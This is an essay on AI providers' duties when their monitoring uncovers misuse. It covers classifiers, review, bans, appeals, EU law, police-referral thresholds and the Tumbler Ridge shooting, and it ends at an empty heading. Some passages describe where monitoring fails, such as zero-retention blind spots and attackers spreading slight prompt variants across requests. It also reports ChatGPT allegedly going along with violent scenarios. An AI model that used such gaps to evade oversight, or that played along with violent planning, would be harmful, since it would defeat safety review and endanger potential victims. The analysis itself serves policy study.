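# What AI Providers Owe Others When Their Own Monitoring Reveals Misuse

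## What AI providers can see, and what they can do about it

Most people who use a large AI model run it on somebody else's computers, such as OpenAI's servers for ChatGPT or Anthropic's for Claude. Companies that run models as a service are called AI providers. Users' messages pass through their systems, so they can check how people use the product. In this usage monitoring, software scans the messages and staff read a small share of them. Providers occasionally find a user who is planning to kill somebody, running a scam, breaking into a company's network or working for a covert propaganda campaign.

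What the provider owes other people at that point is unsettled. The question drew wide public attention after the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had closed the shooter's account months earlier without telling the police. Closing an account keeps the user off the service but may not protect the people the user meant to harm.

### One conversation, from flag to police

In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He listed her hobbies and the places she often went, and described a plan to wait for her in a gym car park and, if she turned him down, shoot her and then himself. He claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that OpenAI detected the warning signs, reviewed the conversation and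 told the FBI.

Software is the first to check a conversation. It scans the user's prompts, the model's answers and any uploads, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. One such tool is the classifier, a model that sorts text or images into categories such as "threat" and "no threat". Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude and runs several during a conversation, each to detect one type of harm, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). They must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, which is far more than human staff could review.

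Another tool, hash-matching, calculates a short fingerprint, or hash, from an uploaded image and checks whether the image is a copy of one already on a list. Providers use it mainly to find images of child sexual abuse. In a 2024 description of its consumer services, OpenAI said that its system temporarily removes a suspect image, a human moderator looks at it, and the company reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, if the moderator finds it illegal. A hash match is strong evidence, but the method only detects material that somebody has already catalogued. The Florida man's messages were new, so software could catch them only by their meaning, which is much less reliable.

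Either tool can raise a flag, an automated signal that a conversation or account needs a closer look. A trained reviewer then reviews the exchange, the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that the company includes this step because automated systems can pick up signs of concern without fully capturing intent. A thriller writer and a murderer, for example, may ask similar questions. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case to specialist investigators, who rate the overall risk against structured criteria and consult mental-health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not specified a target, a means and a time.

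The Florida man had spelled out all three. The FBI passed the information to local investigators, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, with two years of electronic monitoring. His lawyer said he had never owned the guns. Even in a case about as clear as a reviewer is likely to see, the chat combined a real plan with guns that may have been invented, and the reviewer could not have told them apart from the text alone.

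Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. To find it, Anthropic uses software that summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together, which can expose an automated propaganda campaign made up of harmless-looking requests. Investigators may also start with information from outside the system. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners' tips and public sources among their leads, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists reports from users.

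A provider finds only what it looks for and has the staff to read. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at one time searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material but not for psychological distress, and the company missed the scale of the disturbing conversations on its service. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with millions of messages. Providers choose what to search for and how many staff to assign, so any duty that rests on what they know will depend on those choices.

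### Where the view ends

The Florida man was using OpenAI's own consumer product, where the company can see about as much as it ever can. Businesses more often connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface, or API. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these may include prompts and answers. Approved customers can have zero data retention, which keeps the content out of the logs and makes the customer responsible for ensuring that its users follow the rules. OpenAI still keeps images that may show child abuse for manual review, regardless of the contract. Under Anthropic's version of zero data retention, the company ordinarily stores neither prompts nor answers but does keep its classifiers' results, so it can know that a classifier flagged something but have no text for a reviewer to read.

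Automated checks still run on each request, but the provider loses the ability to compare requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and each looks unremarkable alone. Anthropic gives this example in its policy *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Since 9 June 2026, the policy has required 30-day retention for Anthropic's most capable models, even for customers who previously had none, though Anthropic has since exempted some of those customers. Staff can read the stored text only by a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

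Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, found retention hard to accept, and both companies have been building alternatives. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system in which software looks for patterns across related interactions, while OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Flags go straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them.

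These designs protect confidential records, but they also leave the provider knowing less about misuse. If an employee uses a bank's Claude account to plan a fraud, the bank's security team gets the alert and decides what to do. OpenAI, which sees only a category and a severity score, may know enough to cut off access but could hardly tell the police whom to worry about.

Providers also know less about people who use their models through resellers or other companies' apps. Requests from a homework app arrive under the app maker's account, so the provider may see a threat without knowing who typed it. When customers use Anthropic's strongest models through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, the retained data stays in those clouds. Someone other than the account's owner can also be using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's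 API key, the password that identifies a paying customer, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without sending the developer any messages. The developer then has no logs to search or accounts to close. OpenAI noted in its February 2026 threat report that offenders may use different AI models at different points in an operation. A provider may therefore see only one step of a scheme, and a user it bans can carry on with another model. Because this makes bans less effective, it is a reason to consider telling somebody who can deal with the person.

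### Three kinds of misuse

Planned violence is the most urgent kind of misuse. The Florida man had given himself until the end of the month, and other users may give less notice or none. Sometimes the target is a specific person, such as the former girlfriend, and sometimes it is a school or a crowd, or the user never mentions one. The police are usually the right people to tell because they can question a suspect and make an arrest, but a parent may be better placed to act when the user is a teenager.

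A romance scam can take months, whereas one intruder in Anthropic's September 2026 report went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Hackers often leave their victims' names in the traffic. Anthropic's investigators identified more than 20 organisations in the plans and operations of one Russian espionage group. If a provider warns such an organisation, its engineers can shut the intruder out the same day. Scam victims are harder to identify. OpenAI has banned accounts that posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials, according to Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026), but a provider that sees a scammer drafting a message may have no idea who will receive it. The bank that handles the payment, or the site that carries the message, has a better chance of intervening.

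An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. The harm usually builds slowly and spreads across the public, though an individual may also be a target. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), one user with links to Chinese law enforcement wanted help planning an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. An emergency call to the police would rarely achieve much against a campaign like that, but social media companies can remove its fake accounts, and journalists and governments can expose it.

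### What a provider can do

Providers' possible responses can be ranked roughly by how far information travels. At the lowest level, the model refuses, as ChatGPT did with the campaign against the Japanese prime minister, or the provider steers it away from a harmful answer. OpenAI went a little further in October 2026. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone is fixating on violence, and that the company may pause the account if this happens several times. The next steps are to warn the user and then to ban them, and providers also try to stop banned users from opening new accounts. Anthropic alone banned millions of accounts in the first half of 2026. All of these responses stay between the company and the user, and OpenAI says that most of its enforcement does too.

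The provider can also preserve evidence by keeping a conversation past its normal deletion date in case investigators need it. It can go further by telling others. It may warn the target or another company, or make a referral, which is a report to police or another authority on its own initiative. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The provider may also publish a threat report, a public account of misuse it has found and stopped. A referral is usually harsher for the user than a threat report, even though it reaches fewer people, because it generally has to name someone to be useful. Providers can combine these steps. In the cases described in its September report, Anthropic cut off the activity, shared intelligence with authorities and industry where it thought this appropriate, and then published.

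### What "duty" means

People who argue about whether a provider "had a duty" to act often mean different things, so it helps to use separate terms. A legal duty is something the law requires. For example, US providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material, even under a zero-retention contract.

A commitment is something that the law permits and the company has promised. Companies write their own commitments and can change them. One example is OpenAI's statement that it notifies police of imminent and credible threats. Another is its policy of giving governments user data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

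A moral duty is something ethics may require whether or not a law or policy mentions it. A provider that stays silent about a threat might break a moral duty even if it meets all its legal duties. Anthropic appeals to something like a moral duty when it says it publishes threat reports because of "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse".

### The moral case for acting, and against

The argument for acting starts with what the provider knows. If a man confides a murder plan to a chatbot and to nobody else, the provider may be the only other party able to prevent the murder. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because a life is at stake and the rescuer would only get muddy clothes. Reporting the plan to the police seems to demand about as little of a company. The provider is also more involved than a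 passer-by, because it supplied the tool.

These reasons do not always apply to the same cases. Having supplied the tool matters a lot when the model wrote the malware or ran the intrusion, but much less in the case of the Florida man, who could have waited in a car park without ChatGPT's help. In his case, the main reason is what the provider knew.

The first argument against acting is privacy. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, found from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT prompts to improve the models, as well as for safety review, and that some of these prompts contain sensitive personal information. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the angry reaction when OpenAI disclosed that it scans conversations and may report some to the police. OpenAI itself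 has treated privacy as decisive in some cases. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* describes OpenAI's policy of not automatically referring suicidal users to the police.

Because providers already scan every user's chats, referring one user to the police adds little direct loss of privacy. But users who know that a chat can end up with the police may become guarded, including troubled people who would have done better to talk.

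The possibility of error weakens the comparison with Singer's pond. The passer-by can see the child, but a reviewer sees only text, and most people who write violent things are not about to do them. Intervening requires little sacrifice from the company, but a mistake mainly harms someone else, perhaps a teenager who was showing off and now has armed officers at the door.

Reporting users to the authorities also raises a worry about private policing. A company writes the rules, searches its customers' messages without a warrant and chooses which customers to report. A user who successfully appeals a ban can get the account back, but an appeal cannot undo a police visit. A company that fears the consequences of knowing about misuse may also decide to monitor less. And the authorities are not always safe to report to. The user who wanted to smear Japan's prime minister had links to law enforcement,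 and a rule of always reporting to the local police would have sent the file to his colleagues.

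## Closing the account

Providers deal with most of the misuse they find by warning the user or closing the account. A ban is quick and needs no help from the police or a court, because the contract every user accepts on signing up gives the provider that power. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* let the company restrict, suspend or end access if it determines, "acting reasonably and objectively", that a user has broken its rules. It can also act when someone's use of the service could cause harm to anyone, so it can ban a user without establishing a breach of the rules, even on a suspicion too weak to take to the police.

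### From warning to appeal

Many cases begin with a milder measure than closing the account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists lesser measures, including warnings and blocks on sharing particular content, and says the choice depends partly on how serious the violation is and whether the user has a record. Anthropic also sends warnings, and for API customers it ties them to the level of violations across the whole account, which makes sense when one account may carry requests from thousands of people. OpenAI has a "zero-tolerance policy" on using its tools to assist violence, and aims to revoke access immediately once it decides someone has committed a bannable offence.

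A banned user may have other accounts, so OpenAI may ban those too and try to stop the user from opening new ones. A shared payment card or device can link two accounts, although families and colleagues also share them. Identity checks are more reliable. Anthropic has started asking for them in some situations, partly to prevent abuse, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. OpenAI requires some users to verify their identity or age and may deactivate the accounts of those who don't.

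If the case might matter later, the provider also has to save the evidence before it disappears. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026), from the policy institute The Future Society, notes that OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's temporary chats for 30 days. Anthropic lets every banned user delete their account, so a suspect may be able to remove part of the record unless the company has saved a copy. US government agencies can ask Anthropic to preserve data for 90 days, though such a request does not by itself oblige the company to disclose anything. But an agency can only ask if it knows about the case, and until then the provider has to decide whether to preserve the data.

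Users find out their account is closed when they next try to log in, if not before. OpenAI says it "may notify" people of the reasons for its decisions. In its European terms, it promises reasonable efforts to give notice before terminating an account, unless notice would be inappropriate or unlawful, or continued access would cause damage. That last exception would cover someone planning an attack.

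Users can appeal after their account is closed. OpenAI added this option to its terms in November 2023 (Bai, 2023, *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts*). OpenAI now emails banned users a link to the appeal form, while Anthropic's users have to log in to the banned account to find the form.

### What the ban figures can show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 10.6% of appeals and about 0.4% of all bans.

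The share of bans that were wrong may be much higher than that 0.4%, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic made about 1.2 million mistakes in six months. If every unappealed ban was right, it may have made as few as 42,000. The published totals are consistent with either figure. People with a free account may find it easier to open another one than to appeal, and a spammer with a thousand accounts has little reason to appeal any of them.

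Appeals can also fail when the user is right. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrongly suspended a number of accounts on 5 June 2026 because of a technical fault, and restored them in under three hours. But in *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, rvarella complained that the company was rejecting appeals without explanation after a bug had deactivated accounts. A reply confirmed the bug and told anyone still locked out to open a support ticket. One thread can't show how common this was, but it is a reason not to assume that every rejected appeal means the ban was correct.

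The 11.4 million total also combines bans for harmful use with bans for breaching Anthropic's terms of service or signing up from a country where it does not offer Claude, so readers can infer very little from it about how many dangerous people Anthropic found.

The reason the number rose so fast is also unclear. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months, about an eighth as many. More users, more automated sign-ups or stricter enforcement could all have contributed. Appeals have also become more likely to succeed. Anthropic reversed 1,500 bans on 36,000 appeals in the second half of 2024, or about 4%, compared with 10.6% later. The increase could mean that the company now makes more mistakes, or that its reviewers have become more willing to correct them. A better test would be for staff to recheck a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed, and publish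 the results for each type of violation.

### Ban now or keep watching

Once a provider bans someone, it stops learning about them. If it leaves a scammer's account open for another week, it may discover accomplices, other accounts and the names of victims. If it leaves a violent user's account open, it may learn whether there is a target or a date, which would help it decide whether to call the police.

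While a provider watches an account instead of closing it, it goes on serving someone it believes to be dangerous. Some intrusions take only hours, so a provider that watches for a week could be assisting the misuse the whole time. Watching is easier to defend when the harm builds slowly, as in many influence operations, and when the model can refuse the harmful requests in the meantime. Even then, somebody should set a date for the decision, or the provider may let the misuse continue by default. OpenAI's policy of immediate revocation avoids that risk, but the company learns less. The policy applies only after OpenAI has decided that an offence deserves a ban, though, which can take an investigator some time.

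Providers also have to decide what to tell the user. An innocent user needs to know which rule they supposedly broke, because otherwise they can do little in an appeal except deny wrongdoing. A guilty user may use the explanation to work out how they were caught. They may also destroy evidence and warn others, but the ban alerts them even without an explanation, so withholding the reason mostly protects the detection method and the details of any investigation. The provider can usually protect both while naming the rule and the general kind of conduct, which is enough for most honest users to respond.

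Deciding how many accounts to close is harder. If 50 accounts are running one propaganda campaign, banning one of them achieves almost nothing. But accounts can look connected for innocent reasons, and a mistaken group ban affects all their users at once. In April 2026 Anthropic's automated safeguards suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, cutting employees off from their work, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). The firm complained that it had received no explanation and could appeal only through a Google Form. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic later restored access and that a false positive was the only apparent explanation.

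Anthropic's help page now distinguishes between a user in good standing and an organisation on hold, and lets the user request a review of the organisation's case. Providers should take similar care with stolen accounts. The company whose API key criminals used for three weeks was a victim, and a permanent ban would have punished it for the theft. OpenAI says it may suspend a compromised account temporarily to protect its owner.

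### What EU law adds

Users in the European Union have some rights that do not depend on the provider's goodwill. They come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on how online services handle illegal content and breaches of their own rules. The text published by the Council of the EU sets duties in layers:

| Type of service | Main duty when it bans someone |
|---|---|
| Any online intermediary | Enforce its terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights |
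| Hosting service, which stores information at users' request | Also give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons |
| Online platform, which also spreads that information to the public | Also hear complaints and take part in outside dispute settlement |

A provider must give a statement of reasons when it bans a user over information that the user provided. The statement must set out the facts the provider relied on, the law or contract term at issue, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. The user must receive it no later than the day the ban takes effect. No statement is required if the provider does not have the user's contact details, if the information is deceptive high-volume commercial content such as spam, or if the provider is following an official order to act against illegal content. The article has no exception for a provider that does not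 want to alert a suspect, but it requires only as much detail as is "reasonably possible under the given circumstances", which may leave some room to withhold sensitive details. The duty begins with the restriction, so a provider that keeps monitoring a user without restricting them does not yet owe this explanation.

Platforms must give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, and may not leave the decision on a complaint to software alone. A user who loses can go to a certified outside body, which normally decides within 90 days. Its decision cannot bind the platform, but if it sides with the user, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The user can also go to court. Small companies are generally exempt from these duties.

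Whether a ban over a private chat triggers these rights depends on what kind of service a chatbot is. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because users supply prompts and expect it to store them. They reject Hacker and colleagues' earlier argument that it cannot be one because the model, rather than the user, writes the text. On Lorente and Gardhouse's reading, OpenAI should give a statement of reasons to a user it bans over a private conversation. The platform rules on complaints would cover most custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that users can publish for others, but not private prompts, because these do not reach the public.

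OpenAI and Anthropic differ on which of their services they treat as covered by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). OpenAI's report for 2024 covered its search tool, custom GPTs, the store that lists them and its forums. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* adds ChatGPT and the video generator Sora 1, and says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through the DSA's complaint system. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says the law applies to only "some aspects" of Claude.ai. Its overview does not list them, but the report's account of blocking links through an outside search provider suggests that web search is one. A Claude user banned over an ordinary chat may therefore have to rely on Anthropic's own appeal form.

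The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts the search feature's average at about 185.6 million for the six months to September. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the wider risks its service creates and submit to independent audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission has not decided whether it will ever designate the chat function separately. The designation does not give banned users a new right of appeal, because the DSA's complaint rules apply to online platforms, not search engines.

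The DSA may at least produce better figures. It requires providers to publish how many complaints they received and how often they reversed a decision, along with indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. Comparing companies will still be difficult. OpenAI, for example, counts some warnings as suspensions, and records two actions when it removes a piece of content and closes the account behind it.

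### After the ban

A banned user can come back under another name, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did with a second account. OpenAI includes people who repeatedly try to misuse its services among its "hard cases". Identity checks make returning harder, but they also require many innocent users to hand over personal documents. They also don't stop a banned user from moving to an open-weight model or to another company that has no record of the misuse.

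A provider can't follow the people it bans, so it is hard to know how often they move to another model. A hacker who has built tools around one model has to rebuild them, perhaps around a weaker one, and a victim may use the delay to fix the flaw. For someone planning a shooting, like the Florida man, moving takes almost no effort. If OpenAI had only closed his account, his former girlfriend would have been in about as much danger as before, and the company could no longer have seen whether he was getting closer to acting.

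The argument that a ban ends the provider's responsibility is fairly strong where the tool itself is concerned. A company that cuts off a scammer has stopped helping with the scam, and it has no authority to arrest anyone or search a house. It also could not investigate 11.4 million people in six months, and nobody would want it to. If an account's only fault is an unsupported location, the provider has nothing more to do after closing it.

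If a provider has good reason to think a user will hurt someone with or without the model, banning the user does not weaken the reason to act. OpenAI's policy reflects this by providing for contacting others in some sensitive cases, as well as banning the user. The EU goes further and requires hosting services to report suspected threats to life. A reviewer closing an account could ask whether the harm is still likely once the user has lost access. If so, the provider should at least preserve the evidence and have someone promptly decide whether to tell anybody else.

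## Deciding whether to tell the police about a possible attack

When a provider finds a user writing about killing people, it can ban them within minutes, but deciding whether to report them to the police is much harder. OpenAI faced this decision in June 2025 about a teenager in Canada, and it did not tell the police.

### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the main events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). In June 2025, an automated system detected a ChatGPT account that seemed to be breaking OpenAI's usage policy. Human reviewers considered whether to ban the account and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned it but made no referral because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

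About eight months later, on 10 February 2026, the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a rural town in British Columbia. The victims were her mother, her stepbrother, and five students and an educational assistant at a school, where she then killed herself (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, 2026). About 25 other people were injured (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

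OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*. Once the shooter's name was public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. It gave the police that account too. O'Leary did not describe the second account's contents, so it may or may not have contained more warning signs.

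OpenAI has said that it considered alerting the Canadian authorities, but the details of the staff debate come mainly from the Wall Street Journal. About a dozen employees reportedly discussed whether to call the police about messages that described gun violence over several days. Accounts differ on how the debate ended. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the group decided against calling, The Decoder reports that management made that decision, and The Next Web (2026) reports that employees recommended reporting the account and were overruled. If the last account is right, the people closest to the evidence thought it was strong enough to justify a report, and OpenAI's problem was partly about who had the final say.

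Other claims are less well supported. In September 2026 the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were details of the shooter's chats, alleging that ChatGPT had gone along with violent scenarios set in a classroom. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the magazine did not describe its sources. If the account is accurate, and if the reviewers saw those chats in June 2025, they knew of a kind of target and a weapon, though perhaps no date. The law firm Edelson, which invites victims' families to contact it, suggests in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026) that OpenAI "potentially knew about the shooting before it happened". OpenAI has not confirmed anything that goes that far. British Columbia has since sued the company in California for failing to warn the police,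 according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

The police already knew a good deal about the shooter. Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, writes that officers had made several mental-health calls to her home and that she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Officers had also seized guns from the household, but the lawful owner, who was not the shooter, petitioned to get them back. Some other signs were public. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) describes posts about guns on Reddit and a game she had apparently made on Roblox that simulated a mass shooting in a mall.

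Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April in a letter to the local newspaper, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities. The Next Web points out that he made no specific policy commitments and did not mention any overruled staff. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

### The old threshold and the new one

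A referral threshold is the test a case must meet before a provider tells the authorities. A spokesperson told reporters that OpenAI's test at the time of the ban was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". A threat is credible if there is reason to believe the person means it and could carry it out, and imminent if they may do so soon.

Reviewers can read those words strictly or loosely. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user "may not discuss the target, means, and timing" of an attack and still be dangerous. Her explanation implies that reviewers had previously looked for all three, or at least counted a missing one heavily against a referral. Someone who writes for days about shooting people without naming a place or a date could easily fail to meet that standard.

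The criteria that OpenAI published on 28 April 2026 use nearly the same words as before, and the company still looks for an "imminent and credible" risk. But a reviewer can now infer that risk from the whole pattern of conversations.

O'Leary says that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered it today. That may well be true, but OpenAI reached this judgement after the shooting, when hindsight makes warning signs look clearer, and under heavy pressure from the Canadian government. A more convincing test would be to give experts the shooter's messages mixed with similar ones from users who never attacked anyone, without telling them which was which, and count how many of each they would refer.

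The word "imminent" also fits this case poorly, because the attack came eight months after the ban. If the new rule covers the account, then either OpenAI now treats a danger several months away as imminent, or it would have believed in June that an attack was close and been wrong about the date. Either would be a defensible reason to call the police, but the first is a much broader rule than the published wording suggests and would cover many more users.

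O'Leary wrote in late February that OpenAI had begun working with outside experts on its criteria "several months ago", so at least some of this work probably came before the shooting. If the looser rule was already in force by then, it would have caught the account, but OpenAI did not apply it to a case it had closed. Diab reports that the company agreed in March to review past cases under the new rules. Any provider that loosens its threshold should probably do the same for its recent bans for violence, since some of those people may still be planning an attack.

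A referral in June 2025 might not have prevented the attack. The RCMP would have learned that a young person whom officers already knew to be unwell was writing about gun violence. They might then have visited again or reconsidered whether guns should be in the house, but they might also have filed the referral and done nothing more. Nobody can know, so the case is better evidence that OpenAI's threshold was too strict than that a looser one would have saved eight lives.

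### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic has not published a comparable threshold. Its privacy policy allows it to share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, complains that such policies describe what the company may do but not who decides, how fast or by what standard. Outsiders can only try to infer the standard from cases reported in the news.

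On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and, at nine o'clock the following Tuesday, told the San Francisco police that he intended to kill its employees. The man told the San Francisco Standard, which obtained the police report, that he had been joking. As of 4 September, the police had not arrested or charged him.

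An Anthropic spokesperson said the process had worked as intended. But more than three and a half days passed between the message and the report, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that an attack was imminent. Perhaps nobody read the message until after the weekend, in which case Anthropic needs faster review for threats to life. Or perhaps staff read it early and took their time because they doubted it. Anthropic's threshold for reporting would then be lower than OpenAI's, since it reported a threat it did not think was urgent.

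The second case, in Florida, moved faster. Constantin (2026) reports in *You are never truly anonymous* that on 26 September a woman wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day added that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, a human team reviewed them, and Anthropic reported them. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and prosecutors had filed a charge by 30 September. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the charge is a second-degree felony under a Florida statute on written or electronic threats of a mass shooting or act of terrorism. The sheriff says the woman told investigators she uses AI like a "diary".

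| | San Francisco | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened target | Anthropic's chief executive | A sheriff's office |
| Weapon mentioned | A rifle the user said he had bought | A new gun the user said she had |
| User's explanation | He was joking | She uses AI as a diary |
| Known result | No arrest or charge as of 4 September | Arrest and felony charge by 30 September |

The messages look about equally serious, but the legal results were very different. The difference may come partly from the law in each place and partly from the information the police had. Boguslaw, an investigative reporter, notes that Anthropic declined to show officers in San Francisco the actual messages, citing internal policy. Without the messages, an officer has little chance of telling whether someone was making a bad joke or planning an attack.

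The Florida charge also doesn't prove that Anthropic had found an attacker, because the alleged crime is the threat itself. A conviction would show that she made the threat, but not whether she would ever have gone to the sheriff's office with a gun.

Anthropic was the target in San Francisco, which gives it a strong reason to report and better information than usual. It told the Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" through a person-of-interest process, and that it had already been tracking several people involved in incidents it reported. It has good reason to take such threats seriously. According to Brinsa, days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in the company's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. But Boguslaw worries about a company using its customers' chats to protect itself, and sees Anthropic's security programme as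 a form of "pre-crime" policing that also watches activists. One safeguard would be to apply the same threshold whoever the target is, so that if Anthropic calls the police when a user threatens its chief executive, it also calls them when a user makes an equally convincing threat against a former girlfriend.

### Why most referrals may be wrong

Even with an excellent classifier and careful reviewers, a provider could be wrong about most of the people it refers to the police, because only a tiny share of users are planning an attack.

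Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider has 500 million users and 50 of them are planning an attack. Its classifier flags 90% of those 50 and 1 in 10,000 of everyone else, which produces 45 true flags and about 50,000 false ones. Human reviewers read all of them and refer 80% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones to the police. The police therefore receive 36 true referrals and about 500 false ones, so only about 6.7% of the referrals are correct.

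Now suppose that, after a public scandal, the provider tells its reviewers to be less strict. They pass on 95% of the true flags but also 5% of the false ones.

| Invented example | Strict review | Looser review |
|---|---|---|
| True flags / false flags | 45 / about 50,000 | 45 / about 50,000 |
| Attackers referred | 36 | about 43 |
| False referrals | 500 | 2,500 |
| Share of referrals that are right | 6.7% | 1.7% |
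| Attackers missed | 14 | about 7 |

The looser review catches about 7 more attackers but also produces 2,000 more false referrals, or roughly 300 for each extra attacker. The strict review produces about 14 false referrals for each attacker it catches.

Multiplying odds gives the same result and shows how much each stage contributes. Before any checks, the odds that a given user is an attacker are 50 to 500 million, or 1 in 10 million. An attacker is 9,000 times as likely as anyone else to trigger a flag (90% against 0.01%), which raises the odds to about 1 in 1,100. An attacker's flag is 80 times as likely as a false one to pass the strict review (80% against 1%), which raises the odds to about 1 in 14. Under the looser review this last factor drops from 80 to 19, so each referral is weaker evidence that the person is dangerous, and the police would be right to take it less seriously.

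Referrals can be worthwhile even if their hit rate is low. Suppose that every true referral prevents an attack. The strict policy is then worthwhile if preventing one attack matters more than sparing 14 people a false referral, and most people would accept that trade if the attack might kill eight. The looser policy's extra referrals include about 300 false ones for each additional attack prevented. If the police stop only half of the attackers they hear about, the figures double to about 28 and 600. So the right threshold depends a lot on how much harm a false referral does and on what the police do with a true one.

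Improving the classifier would help more than loosening the review. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 users instead of 1 in 10,000, there would be about 5,000 false flags. The looser review would then still refer about 43 attackers, but with 250 false referrals, half as many as the strict review made before. This assumes the reviewers stay as accurate, which may be too hopeful because the remaining flags would probably be harder to judge. O'Leary promised OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems. Those thresholds determine which cases a human reads, but the public has heard much less about them than about the referral criteria. In the example, five attackers never reach a reviewer, so changing the referral criteria would not help catch them.

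Providers' real error rates are much harder to find out. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's quarterly count of referrals how many were right, and even the police may not know. If officers visit a man who has been writing about a shooting and no shooting follows, they may have prevented one, or he may never have intended one. A provider could still learn something by asking the police what they found at each address, such as a weapon, a victim who was already afraid, or nothing. It could then publish the totals.

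### What a false referral costs

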